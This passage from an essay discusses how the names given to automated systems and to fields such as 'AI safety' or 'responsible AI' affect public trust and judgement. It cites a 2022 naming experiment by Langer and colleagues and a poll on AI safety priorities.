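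Experiments suggest that this worry is reasonable. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, to test whether people judge an automated decision system differently when it is called by different names. The name affected how people perceived the system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, for example how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues warned that an organisation could choose a term strategically to influence these judgements, and that studies of public attitudes might fail to replicate if researchers described the same system in different words.

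Those participants were not specialists, like the people in the experiments on moral language, and they were reacting to the name of a machine, not of a field. Researchers do not seem to have run an equivalent test on the terms "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "responsible AI".

Existing opinion polls can't fill the gap. Tom's Hardware mentions one in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety was more important than having the most advanced models. That figure makes it odd that governments have been so keen to drop the word "safety", but it doesn't show whether people were responding to the word or to the idea of protection. A pollster could find out by varying the word between respondents.
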